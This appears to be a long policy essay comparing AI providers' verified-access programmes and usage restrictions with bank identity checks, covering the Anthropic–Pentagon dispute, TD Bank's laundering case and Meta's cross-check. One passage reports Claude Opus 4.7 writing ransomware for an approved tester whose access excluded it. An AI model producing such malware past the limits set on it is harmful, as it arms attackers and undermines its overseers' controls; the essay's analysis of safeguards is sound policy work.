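Knowing a user's age helps protect teenagers only if the safeguards for them work. In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed tests in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes protections that did not work as promised. Until OpenAI can reliably give teenagers the stricter version it has already announced, it has a good reason not to add erotica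 to the adult version.

### Age and consent

Even a perfect age check would not have prevented the abuse on X, since a verified adult can use AI to undress a colleague in a photograph as easily as an anonymous teenager can. If OpenAI does launch an adult mode, it will therefore need to keep refusing sexual images of real people who haven't consented, as well as sexual material about children, whatever the customer's age.

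Checking the customer helps in security work because a bank's tester has permission to attack the bank's systems. But permission for a sexualised image must come from the person in it. A provider could check that permission only by verifying that person, for example by matching the photograph to the customer's identity document and letting customers edit only images of themselves.

On X, the user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, and Fontana and colleagues could not verify those claims. Some of the others may have had the subject's permission, but there is little sign that many legitimate users needed an exemption. Refusing everyone would have inconvenienced perhaps 4% of these users, a very small burden compared with the false refusals that security professionals and biologists face.

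## Government customers and the power to lift restrictions

On 4 March 2026, the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from sensitive military systems. No American company had publicly received that label before, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Like a bank that dislikes a provider's limits, the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere, but it could also try to take away the provider's other customers.

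### What the government's version of Claude allowed

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of what is public about the arrangement comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

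Anthropic had already relaxed its usage terms for the Pentagon to allow offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The court found that these limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and can't see the Pentagon's prompts. On the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but can't change what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

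Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to match phone location records to the name of every resident of an American city. The contract would forbid this, but the work would go ahead unless the model's training led it to decline, and Anthropic would probably never find out.

Some indirect evidence suggests that government versions refuse less. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The court attributed these refusals to the agency's lack of a version tailored to government work. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. This exemption was sensible, since few customers have a better reason to ask about dangerous diseases. The court record doesn't include a count of refusals by both versions on the same prompts,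 which would be needed to measure the difference.

Claude Gov does worse than the exemptions Anthropic gives to banks on the third test, whether the provider monitors approved use. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results for banks that have zero data retention, but it receives nothing from the Pentagon's classified systems. Secrecy makes this gap hard to avoid, but the gap still leaves the Pentagon to police its own use.

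### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

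Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might once have lacked the staff to study the records of millions of people, so nobody needed a law to stop it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the second implies that Claude is essential even though the first implies that it is too dangerous to use.

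Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

### The terms rivals accepted

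OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place. Amodei had written in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use". If so, OpenAI presumably accepted some version of the clause that Anthropic rejected.

OpenAI may have kept some protection. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence that OpenAI's terms are worse, because he wrote it about a competitor within hours of losing the business. He later apologised for its tone and called its assessment out of date in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). A working technical safeguard could restrict the Pentagon more than a contractual ban that Anthropic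 can't enforce.

### The cost to Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

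More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons.

Anthropic prepared these estimates for a lawsuit and assumed that the government could enforce everything it announced. A court order on 26 March limited the immediate damage, so the real loss has probably been much smaller. But contractors still have reason to be nervous. After the government won a later ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

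In the simple model of a seller's decision, a customer that threatens to leave can take away only the margin the seller earns on it, *m*. A government can also take away the seller's margins on other customers, so its threat is far more powerful than its spending alone would suggest.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The table lists the main rulings, including those reported in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

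| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the second law by 2 votes to 1 |

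In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon had at first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also pointed out that the government had kept working with Anthropic despite the alleged risk of sabotage. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

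The D.C. Circuit was considering the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers attempts to "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something.

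The appeals court majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On this reading, a company that trains its model to decline certain military requests could be designated a supply chain risk even if it tells the Pentagon in advance, just as a company that hides a fault in its software could be.

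Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for this reason. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's concern about uncertainty was reasonable, since nobody can predict everything a large AI model will do, and Anthropic could train the next version to behave differently. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same uncertainty applies to the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's rivals. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version of Claude before using it, which gives them a chance to notice unwanted refusals.

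On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also complained that Hegseth denied it any notice or chance to respond, citing urgency in a single sentence. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

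For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including when contractors would install it. Lin's ruling against Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic remained in effect after the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### Who should decide on lawful uses

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

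The Pentagon's best example comes from its negotiator, Emil Michael. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of Anthropic's bans. Nobody would want a ship's crew to wait for a company's approval while a missile approached.

Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions, and that its bans covered two broad areas of use. Such terms leave the government free to do what the seller bans, because the Pentagon can buy another model or build its own. Anthropic offered to help it move to a new supplier and promised to keep providing Claude at nominal cost during the move.

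The promise that every use will be lawful is also weaker than it sounds, because if Amodei is right that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, a use can be lawful simply because Congress hasn't considered it. The government could fairly answer that updating the law is a job for Congress, not Anthropic. But until Congress acts, the officials who want to use the model are also the first to decide what the law allows.

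The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. The argument about elected authority gives the Pentagon a good reason not to buy a model with conditions attached, but it doesn't justify barring a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. An open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation similarly called it "a category error" to punish an American company in this way for keeping its safeguards.

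### When the government narrowed access

In June 2026, by contrast, the administration issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Anthropic launched them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials were worried about hackers using such models to attack critical networks.

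On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable stayed offline longer, although it had more safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, because Anthropic could check a few dozen defenders much more easily than the general public. Fable eventually returned with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic had trained in response to the Amazon researchers' findings.

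OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it. OpenAI did not name them. The company called this a temporary step and said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It released the model more widely in July.

Critics disputed the reasons and the process. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was choosing customers "company by company", without any law or oversight. An order Trump signed earlier in June let the government vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release but described participation as voluntary.

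Government approval could be a better check than a company's own, because officials don't earn more when they approve a lucrative customer. But officials may have other reasons to favour a company, such as its political connections. The second test also requires evidence of legitimate use, and nobody outside the process could see what evidence the 20 customers had provided. A published list of criteria would have helped outsiders to judge the approvals.

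### The fourth test when the buyer is also a regulator

The fourth test is whether safeguards loosen because customers threaten to leave. Anthropic's record with the Pentagon on this test is mixed but mostly good. Anthropic dropped most of its usage restrictions when the Pentagon demanded it, and it is unclear whether the company had concluded that they were unnecessary. It then kept the last two restrictions under much heavier pressure than a private customer could apply.

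Those two bans were contract terms, so keeping them doesn't prove that Anthropic would protect its classifiers or monitoring as firmly. Six months later, it restored zero data retention for some business customers before the replacement monitoring was ready. By contrast, it had told the Pentagon that giving up the bans would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Anthropic seems to defend limits it regards as matters of principle more stubbornly than its ordinary precautions.

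The test also needs adjusting when the buyer can make rules. A company that loosens a safeguard because the law requires it has not sold an exemption. The test should distinguish a demand that applies to every seller, with public reasons and a chance to object, from one used to win a negotiation. Hegseth's January order on contract wording applied to all AI vendors, and each could decide whether to bid, whereas the designation targeted one company after it had said no.

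A provider that needs the government's permission to release its models has a reason to offer that government easier terms. Anthropic also relies on officials to help review applications for the highest level of its security programme. So far there is little sign that Anthropic has offered easier terms in exchange for permission. The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return while Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon, and Anthropic kept both of its bans.

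## What bank identity checks show about paying customers and compliance

AI companies have mostly written the rules of their own access programmes, but the law has required banks to check their customers for decades. Researchers have tested these know-your-customer (KYC) checks from outside, and prosecutors have punished banks that neglected them. Banks show little sign of waiving the checks for richer customers. The greater danger seems to be that a bank neglects the checks on everyone to save money.

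### The parts of a bank's duty

The main US law on these checks is the Bank Secrecy Act, which is enforced by FinCEN, part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) explains what the Act requires. When a jeweller opens a business account, for example, the bank has to verify the jeweller's identity and work out what normal activity for the business would look like. Precious metals are a common cover for money laundering, so the bank should also watch this customer more closely than it would watch a bakery.

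Once the account is open, the bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. It must also report transactions of $5,000 or more that it has reason to suspect, generally within 30 days of noticing them. To make sure this happens, the bank must appoint a responsible officer, train its staff and arrange independent testing.

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compared three of these duties with Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The table extends the comparison to AI access programmes in general.

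| Part of the bank's duty | Closest match in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Photo ID or company registration | Someone other than the approved customer may be typing |
| Assess risk | Questions about the planned work | The same request can serve attack or defence |
| Check risky customers more closely | More evidence for riskier kinds of access | Some customers get fewer refusals and less monitoring together |
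| Monitor activity | Classifiers and stored traffic | Requests have no natural threshold like a sum of money |
| Report to the authorities | Alerts to the AI company or the customer | The Bank Secrecy Act doesn't cover AI companies |

A bank must report a $12,000 cash deposit whatever the customer says about it. An AI company's job is harder because no such threshold separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, and one request for an exploit can matter more than a million requests for marketing copy.

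Banks and AI companies also differ in whether they alert a customer under suspicion. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) lists bans on tipping off customers among anti-money-laundering controls. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can send the alert to the suspected customer.

### Asking for a company without showing ID

The best outside test of know-your-customer (KYC) checks involved firms that set up and sell shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. But if nobody knows who owns one, the police can trace dirty money to the company but not to its owner. International standards therefore call for the owner's identity to be available to the authorities, so in practice the firm selling the company has to check it.

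For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed, and they randomly varied the rest. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned penalties for breaking the rules, or offered to "pay a premium" for confidentiality.

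Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The table shows the results for five versions of the email in the international sample, which included only a few US firms.

| Version of the email | Sent | Certified ID required | Weaker ID required | No ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
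| Extra payment offered | 381 | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorist financing risk | 425 | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

When customers offered to pay extra, the share of firms that required certified ID fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, even though international guidance treats such offers as a warning sign that should lead firms to ask for more documents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that money reduced compliance, and in the longer report they concluded that many providers "can be bribed to flout international rules".

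The numbers don't really support the conclusion that the extra money bought anonymity. If it had, more firms should have offered a company without ID, but that share also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though this second drop may be due to chance. The largest increase was in emails that got no reply, so some careful firms may have ignored a suspicious customer. On average, a customer offering extra money would have needed to email about 17 firms to find one that asked for no ID, compared with about 12 for the low-risk customer.

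A few firms put a price on secrecy. One replied to an email designed to suggest terrorist financing by offering an anonymous company for an extra $25. Another responded angrily to a similar email, then wrote that it wouldn't consider the work for less than $5,000 a month. The $25 offer was a clear case of a firm selling an exemption from identity checks, but the experiment doesn't show that such offers were common.

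### Enforcement made more difference than rules

In a separate US sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no ID, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. The United States did not license these firms at the time. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, all places with a reputation for secrecy, never offered to set up a company without ID. Findley and colleagues credit licensing and audits for the near-perfect results in several countries.

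Telling firms about the international rules had no clear effect, and neither did mentioning penalties from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets them. But when the email to US firms mentioned enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the share offering a company without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms presumably fear the FATF less than a tax agency that can inspect their books. An AI company's published policy may likewise achieve little unless somebody with power over the company checks compliance.

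Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after years of stricter rules on company ownership. The share of emails that led to a demand for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and the share that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%. They approached a different pool of firms this time, so compliance may not have worsened, but there was no sign that it had improved.

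The UK's public register of company owners looked strict on paper, but owners only had to declare themselves and didn't have to prove anything. One entry was for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Anthropic and OpenAI verify identity much more carefully, but they also accept declarations without proof for some other conditions.

### Banks and richer customers

Firms that sell shell companies are often small and lightly regulated, so they may behave differently from banks. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) therefore set up real companies with different levels of risk and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks responded to high-risk and low-risk companies in almost the same way, and the amount of money on offer made no real difference.

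*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier draft (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), describes emails that mentioned business worth more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. A profit-seeking bank should have been keener on the largest customer and more worried about the riskiest one. The researchers think the banks weighed neither profit nor risk, and that staff followed routines that took little account of who was asking.

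This is some evidence against the idea that sellers naturally relax checks for big customers, though it covers only the first exchange of emails. Banks replied to 23% of the messages, and $30 million of business may be too little to matter to a very large bank. A manager who might lose an existing client worth millions in fees could behave differently from an employee answering an unexpected email.

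These banks do well at ignoring money, which is part of the second test of refusal integrity, but they weigh evidence badly. Marcus Pleyer, then president of the FATF, complained in 2021 that most banks and companies took "a basic tick-box approach" and didn't focus on the real risks.

AI companies could end up in the same position. Helton, a security tester, applied to Anthropic's programme in April 2026 and got approval a few days later. The approval excluded writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them), but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. Helton concluded that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust". This was one person's experience, and Anthropic's requirements are now much more detailed. The added detail will help only if reviewers think about what the evidence means and don't just check that every document is there.

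### TD Bank's flat budget

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to launder money. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), describes a bank that had a compliance officer, written policies and some working controls, but wouldn't pay for enough monitoring.

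Senior executives at TD Bank expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent roughly a tenth as much as similar banks. The two executives in charge of the controls listed staying within the flat budget as an achievement in their annual self-assessments.

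The savings affected monitoring most. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's automated system did not check 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. Many of these were low-risk, but the bank never systematically reviewed its decision to leave them out. It added no detection rules between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. It also applied the same dollar thresholds to sole traders as to Fortune 500 companies.

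In 2015, TD's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. TD started this work but stopped in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of cost. It then told the OCC in three successive annual examinations that the new rules were in development, but it never introduced them.

One set of rules that TD had switched off was designed to flag large cash deposits by businesses. A laundering network posing as a jewellery wholesaler later deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account without triggering an automatic alert. Prosecutors estimated that the old rules would have produced about 161 alerts on that account. TD clearly fails the third test, on monitoring.

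Staff often noticed what the software missed. Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, another replied, "oh it 100% is." But the team that handled internal reports was understaffed, so it told branches to stop reporting certain customers, including Sze's network, unless their behaviour changed or continued for more than 60 days. Some branch employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity.

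### Why TD kept its checks loose

TD had little reason to value the launderers as customers. Sze told staff he used personal accounts for business because the fees were lower, and another network could withdraw cash in Colombia without paying TD fees. The bank gained by spending less on staff and by keeping its service convenient for more than 10 million ordinary customers.

Five employees in TD's branches were the ones who sold exemptions. They took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to open accounts for people who often weren't present and to issue far more bank cards than TD's rules allowed. An AI company faces a similar risk from anyone who can grant access, including an administrator at an approved customer. If one employee can add a stranger to a list of authorised testers, a criminal may need to bribe only that employee.

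By 2019, TD's staff knew that other banks had tightened their rules against the Colombian withdrawals and that launderers were moving to TD as a result. TD considered similar changes but dropped them because they would have required more staff and might have harmed the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

On the fourth test, there is no record of TD's customers threatening to leave over these rules, but the bank left a known weakness unfixed to avoid annoying them. An AI company could do the same. If it leaves its safeguards unchanged while competitors improve theirs, it will probably attract more of the people they turn away, so it may need better monitoring just to stay as safe as before.

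### What the penalties added up to

TD agreed to pay the Justice Department a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit another $452 million, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, its largest ever against a bank. Fortune (2024) put the total for all the agencies at $3.1 billion, less than the sum of these figures because some payments counted towards more than one penalty. The total was more than TD's US bank earned in 2023.

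The OCC also capped the assets of TD's US banking subsidiaries at $434 billion, Investment Executive reported. TD also faces stricter approval for new products and branches. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) suggested that the cap might hurt the bank's value more than the fines, and noted that the OCC can lower the cap if TD doesn't fix its controls.

A cap suits this kind of offence because it takes away the growth the bank had put ahead of its controls. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a ban on releasing stronger models or selling more exemptions until its safeguards improved. Anthropic imposed a similar limit on itself in November 2026 when it paused general releases, but it can end that pause whenever it likes.

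TD must also pay for independent monitors, who will oversee the bank for three years under its plea agreement and for four years under its settlement with FinCEN. A consultant will search old transactions for suspicious activity that TD should have reported. Another review will examine which employees were involved or failed to raise concerns.

Smaller penalties had not worked. In 2013, TD paid $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity on time, a penalty of about 4% of the money involved. Over the next decade, the OCC, the bank's own auditors and several consultants found serious faults in its monitoring that the bank didn't fix. Regular inspections therefore don't guarantee that a bank will behave well, although here they left prosecutors a detailed record.

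US banks' liability for what malicious customers do with their money is narrower than Helton's account suggests. To impose a civil penalty under the Act, FinCEN has to show at least reckless disregard or wilful blindness, so a bank that checks carefully and is still deceived is much safer than one that doesn't check. This standard resembles the negligence rule in Hua and Spier's work on platforms, and it could suit AI companies for the same reason. It would punish a company for ignoring repeated warnings about a customer without making it liable for every crime it failed to predict.

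The Bank Secrecy Act does not require AI companies to verify customers, test their controls independently or report suspicious activity, though they can still face lawsuits and other regulators. Anthropic could cut the budget for reviewing Mythos applications without breaking that law. Helton suspects the first lawsuit over an AI-assisted attack will decide whether checks like Anthropic's give a company any legal protection.

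### What the checks achieve and whom they exclude

Nobody knows with much confidence how much crime KYC checks prevent, because successful laundering stays hidden. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate". He was describing countries' poor results in FATF assessments, so his remark doesn't mean that the checks stop no crime.

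TD's case suggests that bank identity checks have some effect. Sze tried many banks and told investigators that TD was by far the most permissive. The launderers who used Colombian cash machines also came to TD after other banks shut them out. Strict checks at those banks made the crime harder, though they may only have moved it elsewhere. If TD had been equally strict, the launderers would have had to find a weaker bank or a more expensive method.

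The cost of compliance probably depends on which part of the duty a bank is carrying out. Findley and colleagues note that firms in developing countries make identity checks on shell companies more often than firms in rich countries do, and infer that the checks are fairly cheap. Lower wages may explain part of the difference. Monitoring millions of transactions costs much more, since people have to investigate the alerts. When TD began to repair its controls, it nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in six months.

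For AI companies, too, checking a passport once probably costs much less than monitoring an approved customer for years. A company under pressure to save money could keep the visible identity check and quietly cut the monitoring, and honest customers would hardly notice.

KYC also shuts out honest people. In *Global Shell Games*, a fifth of the firms that answered the low-risk email refused the business, though not necessarily because of risk. The customer who resembled a terrorist financier came from Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and advised Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which also describes many people who have done nothing wrong. This customer got no reply 58% of the time, compared with 45% for the low-risk customer.

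Suppose one in 1,000 people who fit this description finances terrorism, and firms can't tell which one. When firms ignore some of these emails, they shut out about 1,000 honest people for every terrorist they stop. This assumes that firms rely only on the description; they would do much better with evidence about the particular customer. AI companies should be careful with nationality for the same reason, since a vaccine researcher in Pakistan may have the same need for a model as one in Norway.

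### Verified accounts in the wrong hands

Identity checks are also spreading to ordinary AI users. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for a government ID and sometimes a selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents, but Anthropic can view them in some cases, such as when it handles an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on this data. Users who fail the check may be able to try again.

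An identity check takes most people a few minutes and requires them to give up some privacy. It is harder on anyone who lacks a suitable document or has good reason to keep their identity secret, such as a journalist researching a violent group. The checks may help Anthropic keep out people it has already banned, but it learns very little from them about what a new customer plans to do.

Bank identity checks also can't show who will use an account afterwards. In July 2020, a camera at a TD branch in New York photographed Sze making a $372,000 cash transaction while the official account holder sat in the background. The bank had an identity on file for each account Sze controlled, but it wasn't his, and more than 500 of the bank's reports on his transactions failed to name him.

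The owner of a verified AI account can lend or sell it in the same way. Even the physical security keys that OpenAI requires don't prevent this, because the owner can hand over the key with the account.

The bribes at TD suggest that getting around an identity check can be cheap when an insider helps. The firms that watch black markets for Anthropic may already know what access to an exempt account costs. If Anthropic published those prices, outsiders could judge how much protection its checks provide. A price of $50 would mean that the checks hardly slow criminals down, whereas $50,000 would be more than most criminals could afford.

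### Checks on buyers of computing power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying KYC earlier, when a company buys the computing power to train an AI model. This would be part of a system that would let governments pause dangerous training. Sellers would have to know who was buying large amounts of computing power, a global register would track the chips, and officials would check where they ended up.

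KYC suits the sale of computing power better than the sale of finished models. Computing power can be counted, like money, so a government can set a threshold that triggers closer checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations in one training run as a possible threshold. The buyers would also be few and large, and Ansari thinks customer checks work best with such buyers.

A threshold can become outdated because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the threshold regularly. Without regular revision, monitoring can become outdated, as it did at TD. The bank kept its official list of high-risk countries up to date, but its monitoring covered only a smaller group that it never updated after 2013.

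The proposal also wouldn't help much with exemptions from refusals. Someone who asks an existing model for an exploit uses a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so no sensible threshold would catch them. The company selling access would still have to decide whom to trust.

### Testing AI companies from outside

Researchers could test those decisions much as Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks, by sending AI companies applications that differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's expected spending or the strength of its evidence. If a company approved large spenders with weak evidence more often than small firms with strong evidence, its programme would fail the second test, regardless of its published rules.

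The number of attempts would also matter. If a dishonest application to Anthropic had a 5% chance of approval each time, the applicant would need 20 attempts on average, which would take about 19 weeks with the seven-day wait after each rejection. A good reviewer should notice the earlier rejections long before then, and an outside test could show whether reviewers do.

Such a study would need safeguards, because false applications could waste reviewers' time and an approved tester would briefly have access to a dangerous tool. In the bank experiment, Findley and colleagues reduced the deception by using real companies that wanted accounts. Researchers studying AI programmes could work with real security firms of different sizes and agree not to use any access they received. The AI company could consent to the study in advance without knowing which applications were part of it.

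## Social media platforms that exempted valuable users

Unlike the banks, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) gave its most valuable users and advertisers more chances to break its rules than it gave everyone else. X, formerly Twitter, gave a mark of trust to almost anyone who paid for a subscription. Leaked documents and a European investigation show how people inside these companies weighed revenue against safety. AI companies' published rules rarely include this kind of information.

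### Cross-check: a second look for important users

Meta's software flags posts that seem to break its rules, and for most users Meta removes them straight away. Under a programme called cross-check, flagged posts by listed users stayed up until a person had reviewed them. These reviewers could apply all of Meta's policies, including exceptions and rules that depend on context, while ordinary users' posts seldom reached anyone who could do so.

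Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) defends cross-check as a way to avoid removing posts by mistake. At the time, Meta made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even with 99% accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day, and a mistake about a newspaper affects many more people than one about a private person. This is a good argument, and AI companies make the same one for reducing false refusals.

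Meta's cross-check programme covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down, according to disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen cited in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Meta's own staff had criticised the programme in 2019. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes an internal review that called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and concluded that listed users could break the rules "without any consequences".

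The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, published its opinion on cross-check in December 2022. Meta told the Board that a decision about a listed user's post could take more than five days on average. Reviewers sometimes received more posts than they could handle, which created a backlog.

If half of a popular post's remaining views happen each day, 97% of its views will have happened after five days, so removing it then prevents only the remaining 3%.

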